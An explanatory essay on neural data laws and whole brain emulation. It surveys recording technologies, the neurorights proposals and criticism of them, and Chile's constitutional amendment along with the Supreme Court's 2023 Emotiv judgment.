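# Neural data protection laws and the prospect of copying minds

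## What neural data are and what it would mean to copy a mind

Neural data are measurements of the nervous system, such as the electrical rhythms a headband picks up from the scalp, the blood flow a hospital scanner tracks through the brain, or the firing of single cells beside an implant. Hospitals and laboratories have collected such data for decades. Companies now collect them too, and since 2021 Chile, several US states and international bodies have adopted rules for them. The drafters mostly had devices in mind, and wanted to settle who may read the signals from a headset or implant and what the reader may do with them.

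Those rules now have to cover uses that few drafters discussed. AI developers train models on large pools of brain recordings. A small research field is also working towards whole brain emulation, a program that would reproduce a particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of people directly dedicated to that goal at under 500 worldwide. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but today's recordings and statutes may still be around if someone does.

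### Ways of recording a nervous system

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. Each recording method catches those pulses, or some consequence of them, from a different distance.

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. The skull and skin blur the signal, so EEG can locate activity only to within about a centimetre, and each reading combines the activity of millions of neurons. But EEG is fast, taking 250 to more than 1,000 samples a second, and it can run for hours or days. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a blink or an eye movement can produce a signal 10 to 100 times larger than the brain's own. Doctors use EEG to monitor epilepsy, and consumer headbands that track sleep or concentration use the same method with fewer electrodes.

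Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen where neurons have been working, rather than their electrical activity. It covers the whole brain, usually in blocks a few millimetres across, and even a block of one cubic millimetre averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons. The blood response takes around ten seconds to rise and fall, so more than 20 spoken words can influence a single image. The person has to lie still inside a machine that can cost over $10 million. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have still reconstructed continuous language from fMRI recordings, using a system that needed 16 hours of calibration to the individual.

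A wristband can pick up signals much further from the brain. When a person moves a finger, the motor cortex sends a command down the spinal cord, motor neurons carry it to the muscle, and the muscle fibres contract. Surface electromyography (sEMG) detects the electrical activity of those fibres through the skin. *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) describes a Meta wristband with 48 electrode pins. People who had never used it could write at 20.9 words per minute by moving their fingers as if they held a pen.

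Sources disagree about whether that counts as neural data. Meta's *Human-Computer Input via a Wrist-Based sEMG Wearable* (2025) presents the band as a sensor of muscle activation that cannot observe brain activity or "inner thoughts". Kaifosh and Reardon, who also work at Meta, call the same signals "a window into the motor commands issued by the central nervous system". The two descriptions are compatible, since the band picks up the brain's commands to the hand but not the thinking behind them, but Meta has an obvious commercial interest in the first. Hanley and colleagues count muscle recordings as brain data. Legislators disagree too. Victory (2025), in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, compares four US state laws and finds that Connecticut's covers only the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord), while those of California, Colorado and Montana also cover the peripheral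 nerves in the rest of the body.

Implanted electrodes can record individual neurons, but only a few of them. The Utah array, long the standard research implant, has 96 channels and often distinguishes well under 150 neurons. Finer probes, which surgeons insert for 10 to 20 minutes during an operation, have recorded about 100 neurons at once. Even such a tiny sample of the brain's some 86 billion neurons can be revealing. In one experiment with five patients, activity in the prefrontal cortex encoded the structure of a word before the person spoke it.

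Most people with such implants have them as part of a brain-computer interface, a device that turns neural activity into commands for a machine. Neuralink uses a surgical robot to thread 1,024 electrodes into the brain, and Reuters reported in January 2026 that the company had 21 trial participants worldwide. In July a paralysed patient in Shanghai became the first person to receive a commercially approved implant, according to China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026). So the most detailed recordings of human brains are starting to come from customers as well as research volunteers.

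No method combines the coverage of a scanner with the detail of an implant. Zanichelli and colleagues regard this trade-off as fundamental and expect that recording every neuron in a living human brain will never be possible. This is a strong forecast about technology, but they base it on physical obstacles, namely the number of electrodes needed and the damage they would do to the tissue.

### Activity and structure

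EEG, fMRI, wristbands and implants all record activity, or what the nervous system was doing at a given time. Structure, by contrast, is which cells there are, their shapes and how they connect. An ordinary MRI scan shows structure in a living person, but only at the scale of folds, regions and large bundles of fibres.

A map of individual connections, called a connectome, requires dead tissue. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. The largest piece of human brain mapped this way by 2025 came from an epilepsy operation and measured about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a whole brain. It contained about 16,000 cells, and imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Reviewers had fully checked 104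 of the cells when the dataset came out. Images of a whole human brain at ten-nanometre resolution would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes.

Zanichelli and colleagues argue that an emulation would need both a wiring map, to lay out the network, and recordings of activity, to set the network's parameters and then check that it behaves like the original. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but electron microscopy captures few of the molecules that determine how strongly one neuron drives the next. Activity recordings show neurons firing, but the wiring between them has to be guessed. Recordings made during a person's lifetime could therefore matter to someone who later tried to build a copy from the preserved brain.

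The distinction also matters for the law because California, Colorado and Connecticut all define neural data as information from measuring the *activity* of the nervous system, and a slice of fixed tissue has no activity to measure.

### Four steps towards a copy

"Copying a mind" can mean anything from keeping a file to running a program that acts as the person would. Four steps along that range raise quite different legal problems.

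A stored recording is the simplest form of neural data, and a great many exist. The Temple University Hospital EEG corpus alone includes seizure recordings from more than 14,000 patients. A recording does nothing by itself, and it contains only what the sensors measured.

Developers train a pooled model on recordings from many people and then use it on others. Brain foundation models are general-purpose pooled models that learn by filling in hidden stretches of a recording. Hanley and colleagues report that one of them, BrainWave, was trained on over 40,000 hours of recordings, compared with roughly 80 hours for a traditional epilepsy detector. Meta's wristband relies on narrower pooled models. In the experiments behind it, a model that Kaifosh and Reardon trained on one person performed poorly on another, and more data from the same person barely helped. Models trained on hundreds to thousands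 of people (up to 6,627 for one task) worked for people outside the training group, and their errors kept falling as the number of people in training grew, which is why developers want so many. Each participant shaped the resulting model slightly, but none could identify a part of it as their own.

A brain digital twin is a computer model fitted to one person's brain data to predict how that brain will behave, for instance how a disease will progress or whether a drug will help. In 2026 twins exist as research prototypes, and their medical use remains mostly a hope. The name can mislead, since a platform called the Digital Twin Brain is far from a copy of any person. It simulates 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, but researchers estimated the connections statistically between three-millimetre blocks of tissue. After they fitted the model to fMRI data, its simulated signal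 correlated at 0.75 with the real one across the cortex. It also predicted moderately well how participants would rate the emotion in a set of pictures (a correlation of about 0.66). It ran at least 65 times slower than a real brain.

Whole brain emulation is the only step that would copy a mind in the full sense. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish it from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means that works, while an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail. They call an emulation "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will probably invent something plausible, because the diary contains too little information to determine what the writer's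 brain was like. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

The same reasoning applies to EEG recordings. More hours of scalp data improve a pooled model or a twin but do not produce an emulation. No human emulation exists, and the fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons, was the most complex animal with a finished wiring map in 2025. Brain scanning alone may not show whether a faithful emulation would be conscious or would be the same person.

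### How a record differs from a brain

Examining a brain requires the person to be present and usually to cooperate. The law protects the brain by protecting the person. For example, a doctor who operates without consent commits a wrong against the patient's body. But a recording of brain activity is stored on someone else's server, and the person's rights over it depend on privacy law, a contract or the rules of a research study.

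The file is easy to copy, and erasing one copy leaves the others intact. It can also be sent across a border in seconds, to a recipient who may be subject to a different law, or to none that the person could practically invoke. The file can also outlive the person. Privacy rights generally belong to living individuals (the "data subject" in European law, the "consumer" in most US statutes), so after the person dies there may be nobody with clear standing to control the recording.

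Old recordings can also be reanalyzed in ways that patients could not have considered when they were made. Temple's seizure recordings date from the early 2000s, and developers have since used them to train several leading brain foundation models, a use that did not exist at the time. Newer models can also help researchers extract information that was previously inaccessible. BrainWave learned to detect early-stage Alzheimer's disease after fine-tuning on five examples. Someone who gave an EEG to a sleep study fifteen years ago never agreed to a dementia test, but with suitable data and a good enough model, somebody might now be able to run one on that recording.

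### The basic tools of privacy law

Privacy statutes differ a good deal, but most use the same few legal tools. Suppose a woman buys an EEG headband to track her sleep.

Consent means that she must agree before the company records her brain, and must know what she is agreeing to. A purpose limit ties the company to the reason it gave for collecting the data. If it collected her brainwaves to score her sleep, it must at least ask her again before using them to work out which advertisements hold her attention. A right of access lets her demand a copy of what the company holds, such as the raw recordings and perhaps the nightly scores computed from them. A right of deletion lets her tell the company to erase it all. Closing her account may not do this, because Hanley and colleagues found that some consumer neurotechnology firms expressly reserve the right to keep data after users delete their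 accounts.

Many laws also impose stricter duties on sensitive data, such as health information. The company might be free to log how often she opens the app unless she objects, but need her clear consent before it collects or uses her brainwave data. As Victory explains, US states have mostly added neural data to the sensitive categories in existing privacy laws instead of creating new rights for the brain. The extra protection can be narrow. In California, it applies only when a business uses the data to infer characteristics about a person.

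The last tool works in the company's favour. If it strips her name, email address and device number from the recordings, many laws treat what is left as de-identified and largely exempt it. The company could then pass her sleep recordings to an AI developer without asking her. The exemption rests on the assumption that nobody can work out whose data they are, which is weaker for brain recordings because their patterns can be as distinctive as a fingerprint. Hanley and colleagues imagine a headband company that trains a model on its own users' data together with a public epilepsy archive, and ask whether the company could discover that one of its customers had been a patient. Nobody has demonstrated this with a brain foundation model, but researchers have carried out attacks of the same type on neuroimaging models and EEG classifiers.

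All of these tools work reasonably well for the stored recording, because a company holds the file and a living woman can complain. It is much less clear what she could delete from a model trained on data from her and ten thousand others, or whether a twin fitted to her brain is her data or the company's product. If a program one day behaved as she would, it might have its own view about being erased. The laws adopted since 2021 have to settle which of these tools still work at each step, and for whom.

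## The first proposals for neurorights, 2017 to 2021

Before any legislature took up neural data, a small group of lawyers, ethicists and neuroscientists debated whether the mind needs its own rights. The earliest version of the idea was "cognitive liberty", which Glen Boire wrote about in 2001 and Wrye Sententia in 2004. According to Ienca's *On Neurorights* (2021), Boire was responding to debates about brain imaging and mind reading, and Sententia to debates about drugs and devices that improve thinking. Both worried mainly about the state. Sententia wanted to update freedom of thought for a time when governments could monitor and manipulate thinking.

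In 2013 the legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz described cognitive liberty as the freedom to use neurotechnology to alter one's own mental states and the freedom to refuse it. He later became a sharp critic of neurorights, but he and their supporters agree that minds deserve protection. The dispute described below is about what form that protection should take.

### Ienca and Andorno's four rights

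The word "neurorights" dates from April 2017, when the bioethicist Marcello Ienca and the legal scholar Roberto Andorno used it in a short companion to a longer article. The longer article, *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno 2017), starts from the view that human rights exist to protect urgent interests against predictable dangers, so new dangers can justify new rights. Its precedent is the 1997 Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights, which recognized a person's right not to know their own genetic information, a right there had been no need to include in earlier instruments. Ienca and Andorno expected neuroscience to require new rights too, and proposed four.

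Their version of cognitive liberty is only the right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology. They consider it the basis of every other freedom, since free speech means little to someone who does not control their own thinking. They added the other rights partly because a device can also read or alter a brain without the person noticing, which involves no coercion.

The right to mental privacy protects brain information from unauthorized collection, storage and use. Ienca and Andorno argue that ordinary privacy rules protect "external" information, and that people normally think before deciding what to make external. A brain recording bypasses that decision, since much of the signal is outside voluntary control. It may also identify the person. In one experiment they cite, a computer recognized 45 volunteers with 94% accuracy from their brains' responses to acronyms such as FBI and DVD.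 The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe would forbid anyone to probe a mind against its owner's will, even with a court order. Ienca and Andorno do not regard the right as absolute. They see some case for scanning a suspect under warrant after a serious crime, but leave open whether that would be forced self-incrimination.

Article 3 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights already protects mental integrity, but "Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology" (2017) argues that lawyers read this protection too narrowly, as a right to mental health. The paper proposes extending it to cover any act that directly accesses and manipulates neural signals, lacks the person's consent, and causes physical or psychological harm. Seizing control of someone's brain-operated wheelchair could meet all three conditions.

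The right to psychological continuity protects a person's habitual thoughts, preferences and choices from changes that other people make without consent. Unlike the right to mental integrity, it can be violated without causing harm. The evidence for it comes largely from deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes send pulses into the brain, often to treat Parkinson's disease. In one study, more than half of the patients felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery, and one said "I feel like a robot". Those patients had agreed to treatment, but a hacker could use the same implant to change someone's moods or impulse control. Ienca and Andorno would also apply the right to subliminal advertising.

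### From the *Nature* paper to five rights

The second proposal came from a larger and more prominent group. In May 2017 the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste brought together neuroscientists, clinicians, ethicists and engineers, including representatives from Google and the neurotechnology company Kernel, for a workshop at Columbia University. *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste and Goering, 2017), a paper with 25 authors, presented the group's conclusions in *Nature* that November. It covered four areas of concern but did not yet include a list of rights.

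Yuste and Goering wanted companies to collect neural data for sharing only if a person opted in after learning who would use it, for what purposes and for how long. They also saw that consent might not protect people who refused, because recordings from many willing people, combined with search histories and fitness data, could support "good enough" conclusions about them. Pooled models now do roughly this when they work on people outside the training group. Yuste and Goering therefore proposed strict regulation of the sale and commercial transfer of neural data, perhaps along the lines of the 1984 US ban on selling organs. They also favoured federated learning, which trains AI while leaving the raw data on each user's device.

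In its discussion of agency and identity, the 2017 paper "Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI" described a man who had used a brain stimulator for depression for seven years and could no longer tell whether his behaviour came from the device, the illness or himself. It proposed adding neurorights clauses to international treaties and creating a new convention to define prohibited acts. It also warned that people would feel pressure to enhance themselves and that armies would race to enhance soldiers, so it called for international limits on augmentation and strict regulation of its military use. To reduce bias, it recommended that likely users, especially those from marginalized groups, help design the algorithms and devices.

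These concerns became rights in 2021, when Yuste wrote with two human rights specialists. Yuste, Genser and Herrmann (2021), in *It's Time for Neuro-Rights*, list five:

- **Identity:** the ability to control one's physical and mental integrity.
- **Agency:** the freedom of thought and free will to choose one's own actions.
- **Mental privacy:** the ability to keep one's thoughts from disclosure.
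- **Fair access to mental augmentation:** a just distribution of the benefits of enhancement.
- **Protection from algorithmic bias:** the ability to keep prejudice out of the technology.

Only mental privacy appears on both lists under the same name. Ienca and Andorno proposed nothing like fair access or protection from bias, which are demands about how societies should manage a technology. *Neurorights*, a 2026 comparison of legal reforms in the global South, still treats their list of four rights as the most influential framework, though not a closed one.

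Yuste also built an organization to campaign for the five rights. The Neurorights Initiative opened at Columbia two years after the workshop and later became part of the Neurorights Foundation, which Yuste set up with the lawyer Jared Genser and the investor Jamie Daves. Falling Walls' *Rafael Yuste's Mission to Safeguard Neurorights in the Age of Neurotechnology* (2024) dates the Foundation to 2022, but the Foundation's own timeline puts its formation before Chile's constitutional amendment of 2021, which the Initiative had helped to inspire. The Foundation aims to get the five rights into international human rights law, national law and ethical guidelines, and to establish a "technocratic oath" for people who develop neurotechnology, modelled on the Hippocratic oath. Its *Academic Supporters* lists both Ienca and Sara Goering, who came from different camps in 2017.

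### Are new human rights needed?

In *Novel Neurorights*, Bublitz (2022) asked the campaigners to stop lobbying. The paper criticized the Initiative's five rights as its website then described them, and some of the criticism does not apply to the four rights Ienca and Andorno proposed.

Bublitz mainly objects that existing law already provides the protections neurorights would add. Legislators write human rights in general terms so that courts can apply them to cases nobody foresaw. A general right to privacy therefore covers the mind, as it covers the bedroom. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis wrote about a person's control over "thoughts, sentiments, and emotions" in the 1890 article that founded the modern right to privacy. If European data protection law doesn't cover some brain recordings, lawmakers can add neural data to its list of sensitive categories.

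Yuste and colleagues had already argued that the existing treaties have gaps. Their main example is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has 173 parties. Article 17 protects privacy and Article 18 protects freedom of thought, but the official commentaries on them, known as General Comments, do not discuss the privacy of thoughts or coercion by technological means. This is a weak reply to the criticism, because a commentary that omits a topic does not exclude it, and one of their own proposed remedies is for UN committees to write new commentaries, which would need no new right. Yuste later told JMIR, a medical publisher, that some of the criticism was "poorly informed" and that some critics might have industry funding. The experts JMIR interviewed said they had none, and funding would not show that Bublitz had misread the treaties.

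Ienca and Andorno have a better answer, which is that brain data is hard to separate from its source, the person's own neural activity, so the law must protect the source as well. This works for the moment of recording, because a scanner may pick up a reaction the person never chose to express or even noticed, whereas a diary contains words the writer chose to put down. It works less well for a stored recording, which, as they point out, others can access without the person present. Their argument justifies strict rules about collection, but a court could derive those from the existing right to privacy.

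The campaigners have since largely dropped their call for new human rights. In 2021 Yuste and colleagues wrote of the need "for new human rights to be created". The Neurorights Foundation now states that "we do not advocate for the creation of new human rights" and aims to interpret and clarify existing ones. Ienca also concluded in 2021 that the simplest approach is to treat neurorights by default as interpretations of existing rights, and to require any proposed new right to pass a test first. Bublitz has therefore mostly won the argument over new human rights, but whether ordinary statutes should single out neural data is a separate dispute.

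A related objection is that new rights devalue old ones. If every serious interest becomes a human right, the label loses its force and governments can ignore it more easily. *Neurorights for Incarcerated Persons* (2022) warns that a longer list could make rights harder to enforce in prisons. Both sides accept a test that the international lawyer Philip Alston proposed in 1984. Under this test, a new right should reflect a fundamentally important value, fit existing law without repeating it, be capable of winning wide international agreement, and be precise enough to create identifiable duties. Ienca and Andorno say their four rights pass, while Bublitz says none of the Initiative's five does.

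Ienca and Andorno reply that cognitive liberty is immune to the objection because every other freedom depends on it. This does not work, because lawyers have said the same of freedom of thought for decades, so the argument could equally show that the right already exists. The genetic precedent is a better reply, since it shows that a narrow right with new content can be added without obvious damage. Bublitz reports a common fear among human rights scholars that new rights weaken old ones, but he gives no example of this happening. He is more persuasive about the drawbacks of new rights. Human rights limit what a democratic majority can decide, and a strong right over neural data could block useful medical research or keep evidence out of a criminal trial. The Initiative had published no assessment of such effects.

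The strongest objection to the five rights is that their terms are vague. On its website, the Initiative promised people "ultimate control" over their decisions, which is among the most disputed notions in the centuries-old philosophical debate about free will. "Personal identity" can mean being the same person at two times, having a certain character, or belonging to a group. Every human right is somewhat abstract, and courts fill in the details, but Bublitz anticipates this point and answers that these rights are unclear at their core as well as at the edges. Ienca agrees in part, noting that Yuste and colleagues use agency, freedom of thought and free will as synonyms although they are quite different. Bublitz does not extend this criticism to mental privacy, and Ienca and Andorno's right to mental integrity, with its three conditions, also looks precise enough for a court to apply.

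### Would copying a mind breach any of them?

Both lists were written to address the reading or altering of minds. Copying is a different act, and Bublitz touches on the difference when rejecting the comparison between neural data and organs. A person who sells a kidney has one fewer, whereas data can be copied without removing the original.

Suppose a company scanned a living woman's brain without her consent and ran the result as a program that remembered her childhood and answered questions as she would. The scan was painless and left her unchanged. Nobody can do this today.

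The right to psychological continuity would not protect her. Ienca and Andorno say that it is meant to prevent "the induced alteration of neural functioning", not access to brain information, and the company has altered nothing. The right to mental integrity would not protect her either, because a breach requires someone to manipulate her neural signals and harm her.

*The Negative Dimension* (Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen, 2025) traces the philosophy behind the name to John Locke, whom many read as saying that a person today is whoever's experiences they can remember. This leads to a contradiction if an old man remembers middle age but has forgotten his youth, which he still remembered in middle age. He is the same person as the middle-aged man, who is the same person as the youth, but he is not the same person as the youth. Derek Parfit fixed the theory by adding beliefs, desires, intentions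 and character to memory, and by requiring only an overlapping chain of connections from each day to the next. The chain holds if at least half the usual number of connections survive over every day.

The woman passes that test easily, but so might the program. If both were the woman who entered the scanner, they would have to be the same person as each other, and they are plainly two. Parfit avoided the contradiction by stipulating that continuity counts as identity only if it does not branch. Taken literally, this means that the company ended the woman's existence by making a copy, even though nothing happened to her. Parfit did not think branching was as bad as death, because she would keep everything she had reason to care about, so he concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. A judge could hardly base a remedy on that conclusion, or on the claim that copying the woman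 ended her existence.

The right, as Ienca and Andorno use it, also doesn't depend on so strict a notion of identity. Ligthart and colleagues doubt that brain stimulation usually comes near Parfit's threshold. The mild electrical stimulation tested for reducing aggression mostly causes itching and tingling. Some cases are more dramatic, such as that of a patient with Tourette's syndrome who slipped into a childlike state when doctors raised the current in his implant, and could not remember it afterwards. But if the right protected only against losing half of one's psychological connections, it would miss most of the personality changes that worried Ienca and Andorno. It makes more sense as a right against having one's personality altered, and making the copy does not alter the woman's personality.

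Using the copy might still breach the right. An advertiser could try a thousand messages on the program, find the one that works, and show it to her. If the message changed her preferences without her awareness, it would resemble the subliminal advertising that Ienca and Andorno want the right to cover. The breach would occur when she saw the message, not when the company made the copy.

The Initiative's right to personal identity is slightly more promising, because the Initiative wrote on its website that it wanted to stop technology "from disrupting the sense of self". Learning that a duplicate exists might well do that. But the woman would have a claim only if she found out about the copy and was disturbed by it, so a company that kept its copy secret would face no claim. She might do better with the philosopher Marya Schechtman's idea of narrative identity, which holds that a person's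 identity is the life story they tell about themselves. If the program wrote to her friends or negotiated with her employer, other people would start attributing to her things that she never did. That is a real injury, but it is close to the injuries to reputation and character that, as Bublitz notes, personality rights already cover in much of continental Europe.

There is one precedent for treating duplication as a wrong in itself. Article 3 of the EU Charter protects mental integrity and, under the same heading, prohibits human reproductive cloning, although cloning need not alter the person who supplies the cells. The analogy is loose, since a clone would share a person's genes but none of their memories. The drafters also banned cloning by name, and lawmakers would probably have to do the same for emulation.

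The right to mental privacy fits the woman's case best. To make the copy, the company had to collect and use her brain information without permission, and whoever runs the program can ask it about things she has never told anyone. The consent procedure in the *Nature* paper would also help, because a company that scanned her for an epilepsy study would have to name copying as a purpose before copying her. Neither list would protect her much if she signed a consent form broad enough to include copying. Ienca and Andorno also allowed an exception to mental privacy for serious crimes. They had in mind a suspect in a scanner, but their reasoning does not obviously rule out a police warrant to question a copy.

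## Chile's constitutional amendment and the Emotiv judgment

Chile was the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. Guido Girardi and four other senators filed the original motion on 7 October 2020. According to Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024), it aimed to protect mental integrity as neurotechnology advanced. Girardi had been working with Rafael Yuste since 2019, and the proposal contained all five of the rights that Yuste's Neurorights Initiative promoted, but none made it into the final amendment. Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri (2026) explain in *Neuroderechos en Chile* that legislators struggled to define words like "mind" and "thoughts" and settled for a much more modest text.

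The amendment, published in the Diario Oficial de la República de Chile as *Ley Núm. 21.383* (2021), is two sentences long. The first requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect life and "physical and psychological integrity". The second requires ordinary legislation to set the "requirements, conditions and restrictions" for using such developments on people, and to "especially protect brain activity, as well as the information coming from it".

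Congress put these sentences at the end of Article 19, number 1, which protects life and integrity. Privacy is in number 4, along with the protection of personal data, which Congress added in 2018. Article 20 lets people go straight to a Court of Appeals when someone violates or threatens certain rights, including those in number 1. A person with a complaint about brain data can therefore use this fast procedure, called a *recurso de protección*, without waiting for detailed rules. Privacy complaints could already take this route, because Article 20 also covers number 4. The amendment leaves almost everything else to ordinary law. It does not define brain activity, require consent, name a regulator or set a penalty.

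The final Senate vote was 39 to 0, and the Chamber of Deputies approved the text in general by 143 to 0 with one abstention. Belisario and colleagues find this unanimity worrying because they see little sign that anyone debated what effect the wording would have. They also consider the amendment redundant. Chile already had constitutional rights to integrity and privacy, a 2006 statute on research with human subjects, a 2012 statute on patients' consent and a 1999 statute on personal data. Bublitz makes the same objection to neurorights in general, and in Chile's case it is largely right. The amendment mainly added an instruction to Congress to pass a further law.

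### The neuroprotection bill

A companion bill, also from 2020, would supply the missing details. La Tercera's *Neurodatos* reported that a Senate committee had approved giving neural data the same status as organs, so that nobody could traffic in the data. Yuste and Goering had suggested much the same comparison in their 2017 paper. The bill would also require strict and specific informed consent for neurotechnology and extend the 2006 research statute to cover it.

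Most of the criticism has come from medicine. Belisario and colleagues warn that the bill would prohibit using brain-computer interfaces on patients who cannot consent, some of whom may have no other way to communicate. The bill's definition of neurotechnology is so wide that it could also cover electroconvulsive therapy, deep brain stimulation and the monitoring of patients under anaesthetic. Doctors treating a stroke often cannot get consent first. These faults are serious, but exceptions for emergencies and for consent by a representative would fix most of them.

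The Senate passed the bill, which then stalled in the Chamber of Deputies. In April 2026, four and a half years after the amendment, it was still in committee. The Chamber's science committee was discussing it again and had invited Yuste to give his views, according to Stanford Law School's 2026 analysis, *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*. Belisario and colleagues, who finished their article in mid-2025, had thought a revival unlikely because the president had not renewed the bill's priority status.

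### Girardi's headset

The amendment reached the courts before any implementing law was in place. The case concerned Insight, a wireless EEG headband made by Emotiv, a company in San Francisco. According to the Supreme Court's judgment (Corte Suprema de Chile, 2023), Girardi, by then a former senator, ordered an Insight from Emotiv's website and received it on 21 March 2022. To use it he had to open an account in Emotiv's cloud and install its software, and he accepted the terms and conditions both times. He chose the free licence over the paid "PRO" one. When he recorded his brain data, Emotiv stored all of it in its cloud, and the free licence did not let him export or import any record of it.

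Girardi brought a *recurso de protección* that listed six risks, including hacking, commercial use of his brain data and someone linking anonymous recordings back to him. He complained that Emotiv kept brain data for "scientific and historical research" even after a user closed the account, which he said violated the right under the 1999 statute to cancel or block one's data. He asked the courts to make Emotiv change its privacy policy for Chilean users, stop selling Insight in Chile until it did, and delete his data.

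Emotiv replied that Girardi had expressly consented to all this and that the risks he raised were hypothetical and common to any online service. It said that users could withdraw consent and request deletion, but that he had never asked and had not answered its emails. According to Emotiv, the data it kept for research were fully anonymised, encrypted and stored apart from users' personal details, so they counted in Chilean law as "statistical data", which the 1999 statute does not cover.

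The Santiago Court of Appeals also asked the authorities for their views. The Public Health Institute and the health ministry said that Insight needed no authorization or registration. The customs service said that Insight did need a customs certificate, but that the service could find none.

On 24 May 2023 the Court of Appeals rejected the claim. *El caso Girardi con Emotiv sobre “neuroderechos”* (Pino Pino, 2025) explains that the court treated the dispute as one about a contract and personal data. Girardi had bought a product and agreed to its terms at every stage. A *recurso de protección* requires an actual violation or a concrete threat, but he had described only what might happen to people's data in general. The court found that Emotiv's policies complied with the 1999 statute and that the company had never refused to delete anything. Because Emotiv was willing to delete Girardi's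 data, the court still ordered it to do so within 15 days, the remedy for which the case later became famous.

### What the Supreme Court decided

The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 9 August 2023, in a judgment written by Justice Ángela Vivanco. The court began with the 2021 amendment, which it called "a direct mandate of protection", and cited several international texts on science and human rights. Most of its reasoning about data comes from the 2006 research statute, Law 20.120. Article 11 requires a person's prior, express, free and informed consent to scientific research. The person must know the research's purpose and risks and can withdraw at any time, and researchers normally have to ask again if the terms change.

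Emotiv argued that once nobody could connect a recording to a person, data protection law no longer applied and the company was free to use it. The Corte Suprema de Chile did not dispute that the recordings were anonymous, but replied that Emotiv first needed the user's consent to research. Removing a name afterwards does not supply that consent. Emotiv also could not infer it from the terms a customer accepts when buying a device, because research needs its own consent, which must state the purpose. More broadly, the court wrote that nobody should use information collected for one purpose for another unless the person it concerns knows and approves.

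The court also considered it essential for the "relevant authority" to examine this kind of technology before anyone sells it in Chile, because brain activity used to be wholly private or measured only by doctors. It concluded that Emotiv had violated the rights to integrity and privacy by selling Insight without all the relevant authorizations and without a proper review by the health authority. Stanford Law School, relying on the judiciary's official summary, describes the violation as the sale of the device and the storage of Girardi's data, but the judgment's conclusion refers only to the sale.

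This part of the reasoning is weak. The health institute had already told the courts that no authorization was necessary, and the only document found to be missing was the customs certificate. Belisario and colleagues point out that the court never identified a legal basis for the new review, which looks more like the pending bill than existing law.

The court's orders were narrower than its reasoning. It allowed the claim "for the sole purpose" of having the Public Health Institute and the customs authority evaluate Insight and take whatever steps the law required to bring its sale, use and data handling into compliance. It separately ordered Emotiv to delete, without further formalities, all the information in its cloud or portals relating to Girardi's use of the device. The court did not stop sales, order a new privacy policy or discuss the licence that prevented Girardi from exporting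 his own recordings.

The deletion order also raises a problem that the judgment does not address. Emotiv could find and delete Girardi's recordings among its research copies only if those copies were not truly anonymous, in which case its main defence was wrong. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, suspect that the copies were not anonymous. They say that Emotiv's "anonymization" was really pseudonymization, which replaces names with codes that someone can reverse, and that the company never explained how it prevented such reversal.

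Stanford Law School reports that the Public Health Institute's review concluded in 2024 that Insight was not a medical device, because Emotiv sold it for research and personal use rather than for diagnosis or treatment. The device therefore fell outside the institute's ordinary powers, much as the institute had told the courts before the ruling. Neither Stanford Law School nor Belisario and colleagues report whether Emotiv deleted the recordings or mention any later Chilean judgment about brain data.

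### Landmark or consumer dispute?

Supporters of neurorights treat the case as a historic victory. *En defensa de los neuroderechos* (Sánchez, Colombara and Monti, 2024) collects essays about it, opening with Yuste's "A historic step". In the title of his essay for the book, the legal scholar Carlos Amunátegui Perelló describes the ruling as the first in the world. He argues in a later article, *Neurotecnologías y neuroderechos*, that brain-computer interfaces make such rights necessary. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues also call the ruling a landmark, but they think the court missed a chance to classify brain recordings as sensitive data under the 1999 statute.

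Pino Pino argues that the case was not about neurorights. The judgment quotes the new constitutional paragraph but never interprets it, so it gives other judges no test to apply. The court ordered a health authority to review the device, though the authority had already reported on it, and ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data, which the company had already offered to do. Girardi could have got the same result by sending the company a request. Pino Pino adds that the law should not let a person accept terms at every stage and then complain about their effects, least of all a doctor who understood the technology.

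He is right about the constitutional paragraph. The judgment's argument about research consent would still work without it, because that argument depends on a statute from 2006. His point about accepting the terms is less convincing. Girardi agreed to let Emotiv record his brain activity and store the results, but the court objected that agreeing to use a headset is not agreeing to take part in research, and Girardi's medical training does not change that.

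The lack of concrete harm is a better objection. Emotiv did not deny that it kept data for research after users left. But by its account, Girardi had never asked it to delete his data, so it had not yet refused him anything.

Belisario and colleagues go further and call the lawsuit a *mise en scène*, staged to legitimise the pending bill. The plaintiff had sponsored the amendment he relied on and was hardly a vulnerable consumer. They concede that the strategy put neurorights on the international agenda. A staged case can still be correctly decided, and the right to refuse research does not depend on being vulnerable. They are more persuasive when they ask why the research statute applied. It concerns research "in a human being", and the court did not explain why analysing stored files counts. The statute also requires a record signed by the participant, the director of the research and the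 director of the institution where it takes place. It is hard to see how a company that sells headbands online would collect those signatures from every customer.

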